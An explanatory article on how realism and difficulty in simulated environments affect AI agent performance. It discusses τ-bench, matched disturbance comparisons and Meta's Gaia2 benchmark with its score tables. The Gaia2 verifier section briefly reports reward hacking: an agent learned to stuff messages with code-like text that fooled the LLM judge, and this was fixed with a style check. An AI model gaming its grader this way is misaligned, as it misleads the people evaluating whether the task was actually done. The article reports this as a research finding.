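# Realism or difficulty: what makes AI agents fail in simulated training environments

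## What realism and difficulty mean, and how to tell their effects apart

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and exchanging messages. A tool is a function in other software, such as one that looks up an order or books a flight. Developers train and test agents in simulated environments, which are software containing tools, data and a check of whether the agent did the task. The environment often includes a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person the agent serves. An environment might be a code repository with a failing test, or a copy of Airbnb or Excel. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for the research group Epoch AI, found that contracts for environments often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

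Builders can make a simulated world more demanding by copying the conditions of real use, such as tools that time out, customers who leave out details, and events that arrive unprompted. In Gaia2, a simulated phone, the clock keeps running while the agent works. Builders can also set harder tasks without these complications. Many environments do both, which makes it hard to tell why an agent failed. An agent that failed because of timeouts needs practice with them, but that practice will do little for an agent that failed because the task was too long.

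### One task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer-service environment whose parts are easy to see. In one of its retail tasks, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

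The agent's first observation consists of the policy document, a list of tools and the customer's opening message. The shop's records are in a database that neither the agent nor the customer can see directly. The agent accesses them by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and its arguments. An ordinary Python program runs the function and returns the result, which is the next observation. Some calls only read the records, while others change the state of the world. For example, a call to the return function marks the order as "return requested".

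Between tool calls the agent writes to the customer, and the language model playing Davis writes back, following a hidden instruction that describes her wishes and her mood (in debt, sad, very brief). The same tool call on the same database always gives the same result, but the customer's wording varies from run to run. When the simulated user sends a stop signal, a program makes the final check. The database must match the single correct outcome, with the bottle returned and nothing else altered, and the agent's messages must contain both 54.04 and 41.64. Each condition scores 0 or 1, and the reward is the product:

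$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

This check is fast and objective, but it misses some errors. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy and still get the full reward.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and an agent's pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves on a single attempt. The result of any one rollout depends a good deal on luck. GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one attempt, but its chance of solving a task on all of eight attempts was only about 25%.

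The same reward can drive training. In reinforcement learning the agent attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that successful behavior becomes more likely. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It takes a group of $G$ rollouts of the same task, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives rollout $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

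that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Suppose two rollouts out of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. For agents, every action in a rollout gets that rollout's score, as Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, set out. (If all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and there is nothing to learn from, which is the trouble with tasks that are too hard.)

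### Three properties called realism, and one called difficulty

People use the word "realism" for at least three properties of an environment, and an environment can have one without the others.

Domain realism is how closely an environment's subject matter resembles real activity. A simulated shop has domain realism, unlike Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. But a simulated shop in which every tool always works instantly may have no other kind of realism.

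Operating conditions are a separate matter, and include delays, tool faults, misleading labels and events that the agent did not set off. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts them with a scheme from robotics, the Markov decision process, which describes a problem by what the agent observes, which actions it has, how the world changes after an action, and what earns reward. For a language-model agent, the counterpart of a robot's badly calibrated camera can be a user's typo or a request in an unexpected language. The counterpart of an imprecise motor can be two tools with the same name, and that of inaccurate physics can be timeouts and half-complete replies. A reward that counts only right answers leaves out the fees and waiting that a real customer would care about.

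Realism also depends on the simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared language models playing customers with real people on the same tasks, and found that the models were more uniform and more cooperative. An environment could have a realistic shop and realistic faults but still have unrealistic users.

Task difficulty is how many steps, how much planning and how much searching a task demands when conditions are clean. In *AgentCE-Bench*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) built an environment with a great deal of difficulty and very little realism of any kind. The agent gets a partly filled grid representing a timetable, shopping list or travel plan, and must fill in the gaps. One setting controls the number of gaps, and more gaps mean more steps. Another controls the number of decoys, which are candidates that fit a gap but break a rule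 about the whole grid, such as a cap on total price. More decoys mean lower scores. The environment has no customer, and the standard version uses static files rather than a server that could fail.

In practice, these properties tend to change together. Suppose Davis doesn't give an order number and just says "the bottle I bought". This makes the user more realistic, but it also makes the task longer, because the agent now has to find her account, list her orders and read through them. A timeout also adds a step, because the agent must try again. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats difficulty and fidelity as distinct qualities, but its account of difficulty shows why they are hard to separate. Builders simplify the states, actions and procedures of the real activity to save money, which also removes the long chains of dependent steps. Restoring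 the detail would make the world more faithful and the tasks harder.

### How to attribute a failure

The basic tool is a matched comparison, which changes one factor and keeps the tasks, the agent and the scoring fixed. To measure the effect of a timeout, researchers can run the agent on a set of tasks with working tools, then on the same tasks with a timeout inserted. Each version should be run several times, since an agent that solves a task once may fail it on another run with nothing changed. The inserted fault should be a disturbance, meaning a change that leaves the goal and the correct outcome the same. If it alters what counts as success, the comparison is between two different tasks.

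Liu and colleagues cite an example from earlier work on tool calling in several languages. When the instructions changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and the error rate of Qwen3-Next-80B, a smaller open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in the arguments in Chinese where the software expected English. The Chinese instructions required no extra planning, so the increase in errors can be attributed to the change of language.

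The effect of vague requests is harder to isolate because vagueness also lengthens the task. One remedy is to compare the vague request with a fully specified control that takes about as many lookups to solve. If the agent succeeds on the control but fails on the vague request, the vagueness caused the failure. If it fails on both, the number of lookups is the more likely cause.

Comparing whole domains can mislead in a similar way. In a successor to *τ-bench*, according to Yang and colleagues, three models earned roughly 74–79% of the reward on retail tasks and 34–49% on telecom tasks. But the telecom tasks were also longer, averaging 59.6 steps against 26.6 for retail, so the gap could come from the subject, the length or both. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) deliberately combines a partial view, noisy sensing and changing rules in a grid game, and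 varies the size of the grid. A larger grid means a longer route and also more time spent under the noise, so results from that setting alone can't separate the two effects.

The usual measure of harm is the disturbance gap, success under clean conditions minus success on the same tasks with the disturbance:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{disturbed}}$$

The disturbance gap resembles the sim-to-real gap, which Liu and colleagues define as a score in simulation minus the same score in reality. But both scores in the disturbance gap come from simulation, so it predicts trouble in deployment only to the extent that the disturbance resembles what happens there.

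The gap has a weakness: it can't be larger than the clean score. An agent that solves 10% of its tasks can lose at most 10 points however fragile it is. So it helps to report retention too, the share of clean success that survives:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{disturbed}}}{S_{\text{clean}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

Figures from *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) show why. One family of its disturbances gives tools misleading names and descriptions. Under these disturbances, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, fell by 37.2 points from a clean score of 51.8%, while the much larger LoopTool-32B fell by 50.9 points from 77.9%. The small model looks more robust by the gap but less robust by retention, since it kept 28% of its clean success and the larger model kept 35%. These figures rest on only 199 clean tasks, so the order of the two retentions is also uncertain. Retention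 also becomes very noisy when the clean score is small. For an agent with ten clean successes, each task gained or lost changes retention by ten points.

Testers also have to run disturbances together, because they cannot work out the combined effect from the separate effects. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), which ran over 15,000 disturbed tool-calling tasks, found that a high success rate on undisturbed tasks did not predict robustness, and that the more harmful disturbance in a mixture did not by itself determine the result.

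### A two-by-two example

The same applies to mixtures of disturbance and difficulty. The cleanest design tests short and long tasks, each with and without the disturbance. The success rates below are invented.

| Invented data | Clean | Disturbed | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 75% |
| Long tasks | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 40% |

The disturbance costs 20 points on short tasks and 30 on long ones, an average of 25. Length costs 30 points under clean conditions and 40 under disturbed ones, an average of 35. If the two effects simply added up, success on long disturbed tasks would be 80 − 20 − 30 = 30%. It is 20%. The extra loss of 10 points is the interaction, which one can also get by subtracting one disturbance effect from the other:

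$$(20 - 50) - (60 - 80) = -10$$

Of the 60-point fall from 80% to 20%, the disturbance alone accounts for 20 points, length alone accounts for 30, and the other 10 appear only when both are present. A tester who ran only the 80% and 20% cells would see the 60-point fall and could attribute all of it to whichever change interested them more.

The table also shows how transcripts of failures can mislead. The agent fails 80 of 100 long tasks with a disturbance, so a disturbance appears in all 80 transcripts. But it also fails 50 of 100 long tasks without one. Unless disturbances help the agent complete tasks it would otherwise fail, most of those 80 failures would have happened anyway.

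Whether two factors appear to interact can depend on whether their effects are compared by subtraction or by ratio. On short tasks, the disturbance leaves three quarters of the successes. If it did the same on long tasks, the success rate would fall from 50% to 37.5%. The 20% success rate on long disturbed tasks is 17.5 points below that figure, but only 10 points below the 30% expected by subtraction. Had the rate been 33%, the combination would have looked milder than expected by subtraction and harsher than expected by ratio. At 20%, it is harsher than expected by both methods, which is a reason to take the interaction in this example seriously.

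Yang and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They gave one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, course-scheduling puzzles of many difficulty levels and rejected each tool call at random with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Even the lower failure rate noticeably hurt performance at all levels, and puzzles with more gaps and decoys suffered most. This looks like the interaction in the table, but the benchmark has only one course puzzle for each combination of gaps and decoys, so the result for any single combination is weak evidence. More importantly, the failure rate applies to each call, and longer puzzles take more calls. At a rate of 0.1, the chance of meeting no faults is 35% for a task of 10 calls and about 0.5% for a task of 50. Some of the extra harm on long tasks must therefore come from meeting more faults. Testing whether an agent deep in a long task copes worse with each fault would require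 fixing the number of faults instead of the rate.

### Three aims that need different evidence

People who argue about realism often want different things from an environment.

Matched comparisons are enough for people who want to find failures before customers do, provided that the disturbances resemble what happens in deployment. These comparisons don't require any training.

Others want to use training to eliminate the failures, but a large disturbance gap is not evidence that this will work. Showing that it works requires two training runs that start from the same model, use the same amount of practice and differ only in the disturbances. It also requires testing the resulting agents on unseen tasks, and preferably on unseen kinds of disturbance, because an agent may only have memorized how to respond to one error message. The disturbance gap can still help with training. *Learning to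 Act under Noise* (2026) measures it during training and uses it to set the amount of noise.

A third group wants skill to carry over to new domains, say from shopping to laboratory work. To show that it does, they have to test agents in environments whose tools and goals differ from those in training, because an agent could become very good at retrying failed calls in one shop and be no better anywhere else.

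How much realism a simulator needs depends on its purpose. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), by Nan Jiang, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Illinois, distinguishes a "digital twin" from a "vibe simulator". A digital twin is close to a replica. Developers deploy what they train in it, so its errors become the agent's errors. A vibe simulator captures only the essential dynamics. Developers discard whatever they train in it and keep the procedure: how to collect data, which algorithm to run, and how to evaluate. Jiang gives the example of a wireless network, where a collaborator objected that modeling reflected radio beams would be a huge research project in itself. A digital twin would need that modeling, but a simulator used only to debug the method would not.

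Jiang adds that a vibe simulator can be crude about its subject but must reproduce the constraints of the real system, such as a ban on free experimentation. Otherwise, the procedure that works in the sandbox may be impossible outside it. The simulator therefore needs realistic conditions but not domain realism. Jiang's scheme doesn't quite cover training on puzzles for general skill, where developers keep the trained agent, as with a twin, but the simulator replicates nothing in particular.

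### Where the ideas come from

Robotics researchers met these problems first, because a policy that works in a physics simulator often fails on a physical robot. One answer was to build better simulators. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, instead trained a neural network to locate simple objects on a table using only simulated images that they did not try to make realistic. Each image had random colors and patterns on every surface, a slightly different camera position, different lights and up to ten irrelevant objects. They hoped that after enough variety the real world would look like one more variation. On 480 real webcam images, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. This method is called domain randomization. The variety helped the network work on real images,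 even though it included variations that no real table would show.

The other line of work kept the simulator but added obstacles found in the real world. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) lists nine obstacles to practical use, including delay, noise, limited data and conditions that drift. Its companion software adds most of them to standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a simulated figure walk. In *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) show how a user can change a few lines of code to make every action take effect, say, 20 time steps late. The task stays the same, so this is a matched comparison. Two of the best algorithms of the time failed quickly when several obstacles were combined, even in mild form. They had trained under the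 same conditions in which they were scored, so they failed because the obstacles made learning harder, not because the conditions were unfamiliar.

Later robotics work gives realism a stronger role in testing. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) examines how well simulated results match real ones for robots that follow instructions using language and camera images. Some simulators match better than others, but this could be because their versions of a task differ slightly. To check, the researchers changed the object to be picked up within one simulator. Success rates changed, but the ranking of the robot policies did not flip. The researchers conclude that the simulator's fidelity matters more than small differences in the task. This is consistent with the 2017 result, because unrealistic variety can be useful for training even if it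 makes for a poor test.

### The case for realism and the case for difficulty

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) applies the sim-to-real gap to AI in general in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. Robots that learn to walk in simulation can then walk in reality, but hammering a nail transfers badly. The head of a robotics company said walking transfers because "the floor doesn't do anything". A hammer moves in the hand, so a small error in the simulated forces can teach a robot a technique that fails with a real hammer.

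Lee thinks the same divide explains where AI has advanced fastest. Go, programming languages and mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, all have exact rules. What a model learns from such material in training holds outside it. Most office work, by contrast, involves other people and the wider world, which he considers almost impossible to simulate. On this view, harder tasks can't make up for missing realism. A longer and more intricate case file won't teach an agent to handle clients if the simulated clients don't behave like real ones. Lee expects these limits on simulation to slow the spread of AI through professions such as law and sales.

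Difficult tasks may help agents generalize because they exercise skills that aren't specific to one domain. In a long task, an agent must break a goal into parts, keep track of progress and notice when a plan has gone wrong. On a crowded screen, it must pick out the few facts that matter. Liu, Guan and colleagues trained agents in several worlds and tested them in others. They found that the amount of information and the planning required correlated with better transfer, while domain realism did not explain the differences. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, within a single environment, practice on hard tasks generally brought larger gains than practice on easy ones. The difference was 8.7 points for a small model doing simulated household chores. Easy practice also helped, raising a larger model's score on hard tasks by 60.1 points on a simulated shopping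 site.

Difficulty is also cheaper to add than realism. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a replica of a website and heard figures around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack, whereas a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Cheap replicas also risk being useless, and one researcher at an AI lab complained of many buggy clones that are no use to anyone. Realistic environments are slow to run, too. According to Yang and colleagues, the environment takes up 34% of evaluation time in WebArena, which simulates websites, and 41% in the successor to *τ-bench*, where a language model plays the customer. Static puzzles avoid nearly all of that time. Math problems often need no environment at all, only an answer that a program can check. But a founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that math tasks, though easy to make, carry over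 less well to other abilities.

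## Gaia2: a simulated phone whose clock keeps running

In *τ-bench*, the agent can take ten seconds or ten minutes over Mei Davis's water bottle, and the shop's database will be the same when it acts. Most agent benchmarks also pause while the agent works, so they can't be used to tell whether an agent is too slow. *ARE* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Agents Research Environments, a platform from Meta whose clock keeps running while the model generates text. The team used the platform to build a benchmark called Gaia2. They could then run the same tasks with the model's delay counted and with it removed, a matched comparison that most benchmarks don't allow.

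### How the platform works

An ARE environment is a collection of apps, each with its own data and tools that act on it. An email app, for example, has one tool that searches the inbox and another that sends a message. Developers label every tool as "read" or "write" depending on whether it changes anything, and decide who may use it. An agent can send a message to the user's mother, but only the simulation can make her reply appear.

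Everything that happens in the environment counts as an event, from a tool call to a canceled ride. The person who writes a task (called a scenario in ARE) also writes the events that will occur and links them in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means the second can't occur until the first has, and the arrow can add a delay. An event with two incoming arrows can't occur until both preceding events have. Some points in the graph are conditions, so the simulation can be set to cancel a ride only if the agent booked it. While the scenario runs, a program queues upcoming events by time and executes each one when the clock reaches it.

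An asynchronous event is a change in the environment that happens on its own schedule, whatever the agent does. For example, a pair of running shoes might come into stock two minutes into the scenario. A friend's reply is different, because it comes only if the agent has written to the friend.

The agent sees only the results of its own tool calls and notifications of some events. A policy determines which events trigger a notification. Under Gaia2's default policy, new emails, new messages and canceled orders do, but new products in the shop don't, so the agent has to keep checking the shop to find out about the shoes. The software adds waiting notifications to the model's input just before each step. If a message arrives while the model is generating text, the model doesn't see it until it has finished.

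The program freezes the simulation while the model decides on a tool call, then moves the clock forward by the time the response took. If the model took 40 seconds, any event due in those 40 seconds now happens. The clock counts the agent's generation time but not time lost to repeated server errors. The agent can look up the time, and it can call a tool that waits for a set period or until the next notification. During a wait, the simulation jumps from event to event, so a scenario that spans hours can run in minutes. Apart from the freezes during requests, the clock stops only between turns, after the agent has reported back to the user.

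### The phone and its tasks

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that runs on a simulated smartphone with 101 tools and 12 apps, including messages, email, a calendar, a shop and a cab service. Each of the phone's ten versions contains the data of a different invented person, such as a retired French physics professor. One phone holds at least 400,000 tokens (word fragments) of content, about as much as several novels.

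People wrote 800 core scenarios for these phones, 160 in each of five groups, called splits. In Search scenarios, the agent must answer a question that takes many lookups, such as which city most of the user's friends live in. In Execution scenarios, it must make many changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under. In Ambiguity scenarios, the request is contradictory, impossible or open to several readings, and the agent should do the clear parts and report the problem. In Adaptability scenarios, something changes after the agent has acted. For example, a friend who was going to view a property proposes a different one. In Time scenarios, the agent must act at a particular moment.

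Another 320 scenarios come from modifying 160 of the core scenarios in two ways. The Noise split adds faulty tools and irrelevant events. The Agent2Agent split replaces the apps with other agents, and the main agent has to message them instead of using the apps' tools. The correct outcome stays the same in both splits, so nobody had to write new solutions.

### Ordering a cab after three minutes

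In one Time scenario, the user asks the agent to message each colleague she is meeting today and ask who is ordering the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent should order the cab itself.

The agent first checks the calendar to see who is in today's meetings. It looks up each person in the chat app, sends the messages one at a time, and waits for a reply. If nobody answers, it calls the tool that orders a ride. If a colleague does answer, the agent should not simply go ahead with the order, because the situation has changed. Time scenarios also contain distractors, events that resemble the one the agent is waiting for, so it can't treat every new message as an answer.

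A program called the verifier compares what the agent did with a solution written by the annotators. It ignores actions that only read information, because there are many reasonable ways to look things up, and checks every action that changed something. The agent must have used each write tool exactly as often as the solution does, so an agent that books a second cab fails. The verifier then pairs each action in the solution with one of the agent's. Details such as the ID of an email must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the wording of a message is close enough. The actions must also follow the order in the graph, so the agent can't book the cab before sending the messages.

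The last check is timing. An action with a deadline may come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. In the solution, the agent orders the ride 180 seconds after sending the messages, so an order passes if it comes 175 to 205 seconds after them. The count starts when the agent sends its messages, so a slow calendar search doesn't affect this check.

Suppose the agent wakes at exactly 180 seconds. It then has 25 seconds to read any notifications, decide and place the order. A model that reasons for 40 seconds will be late even if it decides correctly. It could compensate by waking at 150 seconds, but it would need to estimate its own speed well, and it would miss a reply that arrived at 170. So poor planning, as well as slow reasoning, can contribute to a missed deadline.

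This verifier is stricter than the one in *τ-bench*, which mainly checks the final state of the database. An agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then fixes it fails in Gaia2, even though the final state is right. The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, compared with 72% for a language model that judged each attempt as a whole. But when the team used an early version as the reward in training, an agent learned to fill its messages with code-like text that caused the judge to pass them wrongly. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

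### Scores on the seven splits

The table gives pass@1 for four models from 2025. "High" is the reasoning level the testers set for GPT-5. They ran each scenario three times, and the standard errors are at most 2.3 points.

| Split | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 79.6% | 59.8% | 57.7% | 36.0% |
| Execution | 69.2% | 57.9% | 39.2% | 34.2% |
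| Ambiguity | 51.9% | 24.2% | 18.1% | 8.3% |
| Adaptability | 40.4% | 38.1% | 17.5% | 24.0% |
| Time | 0.0% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Noise | 35.4% | 27.7% | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Agent2Agent | 17.9% | 27.9% | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Average | 42.1% | 34.8% | 25.8% | 20.1% |

All four models did best on long chains of reading and writing. GPT-5 scored about 39 points lower on Adaptability, where the world changes, than on Search. The two splits contain different tasks, so several things other than the changes could explain the difference.

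One is how the annotators made the tasks. They tested scenarios on existing agents and adjusted the difficulty. For Search, according to *ARE*, they soon had trouble writing anything that leading models couldn't solve. The high Search scores therefore partly reflect a shortage of harder questions. (The team's response bears on the choice between realism and difficulty. They now aim for simple tasks in complex environments instead of complex tasks in simple ones.)

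The Adaptability score can also include failures that happen before anything changes. An Adaptability scenario has at least two turns. The agent carries out the original request, and then the change arrives. In the efficient way of running these scenarios, the verifier starts the second turn only if the agent passed the first, so an agent that makes an ordinary mistake in the first turn fails the scenario without encountering the change. If the first turn were as hard as an Execution scenario, GPT-5 would pass it 69.2% of the time and would have to handle about 58% of the changes it encountered to reach 40.4% overall. The first turn is probably easier than that, but nobody can tell from the overall score how many failures came before the change.

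The changes in Adaptability tasks follow from something the agent did, and they arrive after it has reported to the user, when it has no other work in progress. They are therefore also not asynchronous in the strict sense, and it is hard to blame low scores on these tasks on slowness.

The Ambiguity split has a similar limit. The prompt tells the agent to report problems, and the scenario ends when the agent reports one, so the split measures whether the agent notices a problem. It doesn't include users who later answer questions or change their requests.

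### Taking away the delay

The Time split allows a much better comparison, because Gaia2 runs it under two clocks with the same scenarios, models and verifier. In the default mode, the clock advances by the time the model took to respond. In the "instant" mode, every action takes one second of simulated time, however long the model took.

| | Instant | Default | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
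| GPT-5 (high) | 34.4% | 0.0% | 34.4 points | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.7% | 8.1% | 18.6 points | 30% |

With the default clock, GPT-5 loses all the successes it would otherwise have on these scenarios, and Sonnet loses about two thirds of its own. GPT-5 leads Sonnet by 7.7 points when delay doesn't count and trails by 8.1 when it does. In the terms of the two-by-two example, this is an interaction of 15.8 points between the clock and the choice of model. A tester who used only a paused environment would recommend the wrong model for this kind of work.

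But most failures in the Time split would happen even with an extremely fast model. GPT-5 fails every time under the default clock and still fails 65.6% of the time under the instant clock, so removing the delay eliminates about a third of its failures. For Sonnet, the failure rate falls from 91.9% to 73.3%, a reduction of about a fifth.

Some of the remaining failures must be ordinary mistakes, such as writing to the wrong colleague. Others may be mistakes about time, such as waiting for the wrong period or falling for a distractor. A few scenarios may be impossible in this setup, because they require several actions within a narrow window and the agent can make only one call per step. The published scores don't separate these causes. As a rough guide, GPT-5 failed 31% of Execution scenarios and 60% of Adaptability scenarios, which don't mainly test deadlines. A 66% failure rate is not far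 from what those rates suggest for tasks that combine reading, writing and reacting to events. Rescoring the instant runs without the timing check would identify attempts that took the right actions at the wrong time.

Other models fit the same picture, with some exceptions. More reasoning helped GPT-5 on Execution and hurt it on Time:

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Execution | Time, default clock |
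|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o, a much weaker and older model, scored 5.8% on Time, beating GPT-5 at both of its higher reasoning settings. But reasoning doesn't always lower the Time score. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 8.5% on Time with extended thinking and 8.1% without it, and extended thinking also improved its score on every other split. Froger and colleagues note that the extended-thinking version wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps, which may be why the extra thinking didn't lower its Time score.

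*ARE* attributes the small gains of weaker models to their speed, since a fast model has little delay to remove, while *Gaia2* attributes them to the difficulty of the tasks. Difficulty must explain much of the result for Llama 4 Maverick, a small open model by the standards of the group. It scored 1.2% under the default clock and gained only modestly from the instant one, so it would fail nearly all of these scenarios at any speed.

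Delay can also matter outside the Time split. With a limit of 30 minutes per scenario, GPT-5 (high) scored about 10 points lower on Execution and 20 points lower on Search. Some of its best results in the main table therefore came from attempts that ran past that limit. A user who wants an answer sooner would see a less capable agent than the table suggests.

It is unclear whether this is a weakness of the model, because response time depends on the computers that run the model as well as on how much it writes. The same model would score higher on Time on faster hardware. Scores were even lower when the team ran the test in real time, with server problems included, largely because providers limited the rate of requests. The team left those results out because nobody could reproduce them. A developer's first remedy for a missed deadline might therefore be a faster server or a lower reasoning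 setting, neither of which requires a more realistic training environment. *ARE* argues for a more ambitious remedy, agents that adjust their effort to the task, answering easy steps quickly and reasoning at length only about hard ones. Training might teach agents to do this, but the instant-mode experiment doesn't test whether it can.

### Could the scaffold be the cause?

To use a phone, a model needs a scaffold, a program that shows it the notifications and carries out its tool calls. Gaia2's scaffold uses a common loop called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought, makes one tool call, reads the result and starts again. Critics could object that this loop makes any agent slow, because messaging five colleagues takes five rounds of generation when one would be enough.

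Froger and colleagues tested this by letting models make several tool calls in one step. These are the results on the Time split:

| | One call per step | Parallel calls | Change in average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.2% | 2.0% | −3 seconds |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 9.5% | −8 seconds |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 5.2% | 6.7% | +23 seconds |
| GPT-5 (low) | 2.3% | 1.0% | −207 seconds |

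No overall score changed by more than 1.5 points. Parallel calls saved GPT-5 (low) almost three and a half minutes per scenario, in scenarios designed to take at most five minutes, but its score did not improve. On Execution, they saved it over seven minutes, and its score fell from 52.7% to 51.7%. Sonnet's Execution score rose by 1.8 points, and Maverick's fell by 6.3. The team concludes that the models, not the scaffold, limit performance.

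That conclusion is a little too broad. The experiment rules out one fix for the models it tested, which didn't include GPT-5 (high), the model whose score the clock hurt most. Even with parallel calls, an agent can't watch for a reply while it reasons about something else, because it has to finish generating before it sees anything new. The scaffold also deletes the model's intermediate reasoning after every step, which the team acknowledges may not suit GPT-5 and Claude, since they can reason across several tool calls. A model that has to work out the same thing again at each step could be slower and less accurate.

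Later results suggest that scaffolds can greatly lower scores on Time but have so far raised them only a little. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on a subset of Gaia2 with 32 Time scenarios, comparing a plain ReAct loop with seven other scaffolds, most of which divide the work among several agents. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain loop solved 8 of the 32 scenarios, and one of the more elaborate scaffolds solved none. The best scaffold, which solved 12, was the paper's own, in which a subordinate agent can interrupt its work to ask for new instructions or tools. With the other two models, both from DeepSeek, that scaffold solved one more scenario than the plain loop in one case and the same number in the other. Differences of one to four scenarios could easily be luck, but a drop from eight to zero is less likely to be.

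### Adding noise to the same scenarios

The Noise split offers a second matched comparison, though a less precise one. At the default setting, each tool has a 10% chance of failing, and ten random events occur per minute, such as irrelevant emails arriving or new products appearing in the shop. The software also changes some of the tools' descriptions and the form of their inputs. An appendix reports how Claude 4 Sonnet did on the same 160 scenarios at four levels of noise:

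| Noise level | Score | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | | |
| Low | 35.0% | −3.8 points | 112% |
| Default | 23.8% | 7.4 points | 76% |
| High | 8.1% | 23.1 points | 26% |

High noise clearly lowers Sonnet's score, but the effect of the default level is less certain. A little noise is unlikely to have made Sonnet better, so the rise to 35.0% suggests how much these scores vary by chance. Each of the four scores corresponds to a whole number of scenarios out of 160, which suggests a single run at each level. The standard error would then be about 3.5 points for the first three. The main results, averaged over three runs, put Sonnet at 27.7% under the same default noise. With that figure, the drop from the noise-free score shrinks from 7.4 points to 3.5. The default noise probably does some harm, but we can't tell from these runs how much.

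The other models have no published clean score on the 160 scenarios. Averaging their scores on the five core splits gives a rough estimate, assuming that the subset draws on the splits equally. For GPT-5 (high) the average is 48.2%, which would make the gap about 13 points. The same method gives Sonnet 37.6%, about six points above its measured clean score of 31.2%, so it is not much use for finding a gap of seven points. Comparing the Noise split with Search or Execution would be even less reliable, because the 160 scenarios include Ambiguity and Time tasks that models fail without noise.

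Slower agents also face more noise. Random events arrive at a fixed rate per simulated minute, so an agent that takes twice as long on the same task encounters twice as many of them. Similarly, longer puzzles had more faults in the course-scheduling experiment of Yang and colleagues. Because Gaia2 applies its disturbances together, readers can't tell from the score whether failed calls, altered tools or stray emails caused the failures. AgentRobustBench, by contrast, sorts tool faults by type.

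Agent2Agent uses the same 160 scenarios as the noise tests, so the scores can be compared. Sonnet scored 27.9% with other agents in place of the apps, close to its 31.2% under clean conditions. GPT-5 (high) scored 17.9%, half its score under noise. It also did worse than GPT-5 (low), which scored 24.6%, although more reasoning helped GPT-5 on every other split except Time. Slowness may be part of the reason, because every request passes through a second copy of the same slow model. Nobody has published instant-mode scores for Agent2Agent that would confirm this.

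### Models from 2026

The main table and the latency experiment cover only models from 2025. The most recent entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dates from September 30, 2025. Other researchers have since run newer models on parts of the benchmark.

Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, translated four of the splits into ten languages and also tested seven recent models on the English originals. They counted a scenario as solved if any of three attempts passed, which gives higher numbers than pass@1, and they used different scaffolds. With those allowances, the progress is still large:

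| English scenarios, best of three attempts | Search | Execution | Adaptability | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 81.2% | 58.8% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9% | 66.2% | 51.2% | 44.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 94.3% | 73.8% | 55.0% | 42.8% |

All seven models scored highest on Search, followed by Execution, Adaptability and Ambiguity. Search and Execution were also the top two for the four models in the main table, but GPT-5 (high) and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on Ambiguity than on Adaptability. Caciolai and colleagues left Time, Noise and Agent2Agent for later, saying that leading agents were furthest from mastering those splits even in English.

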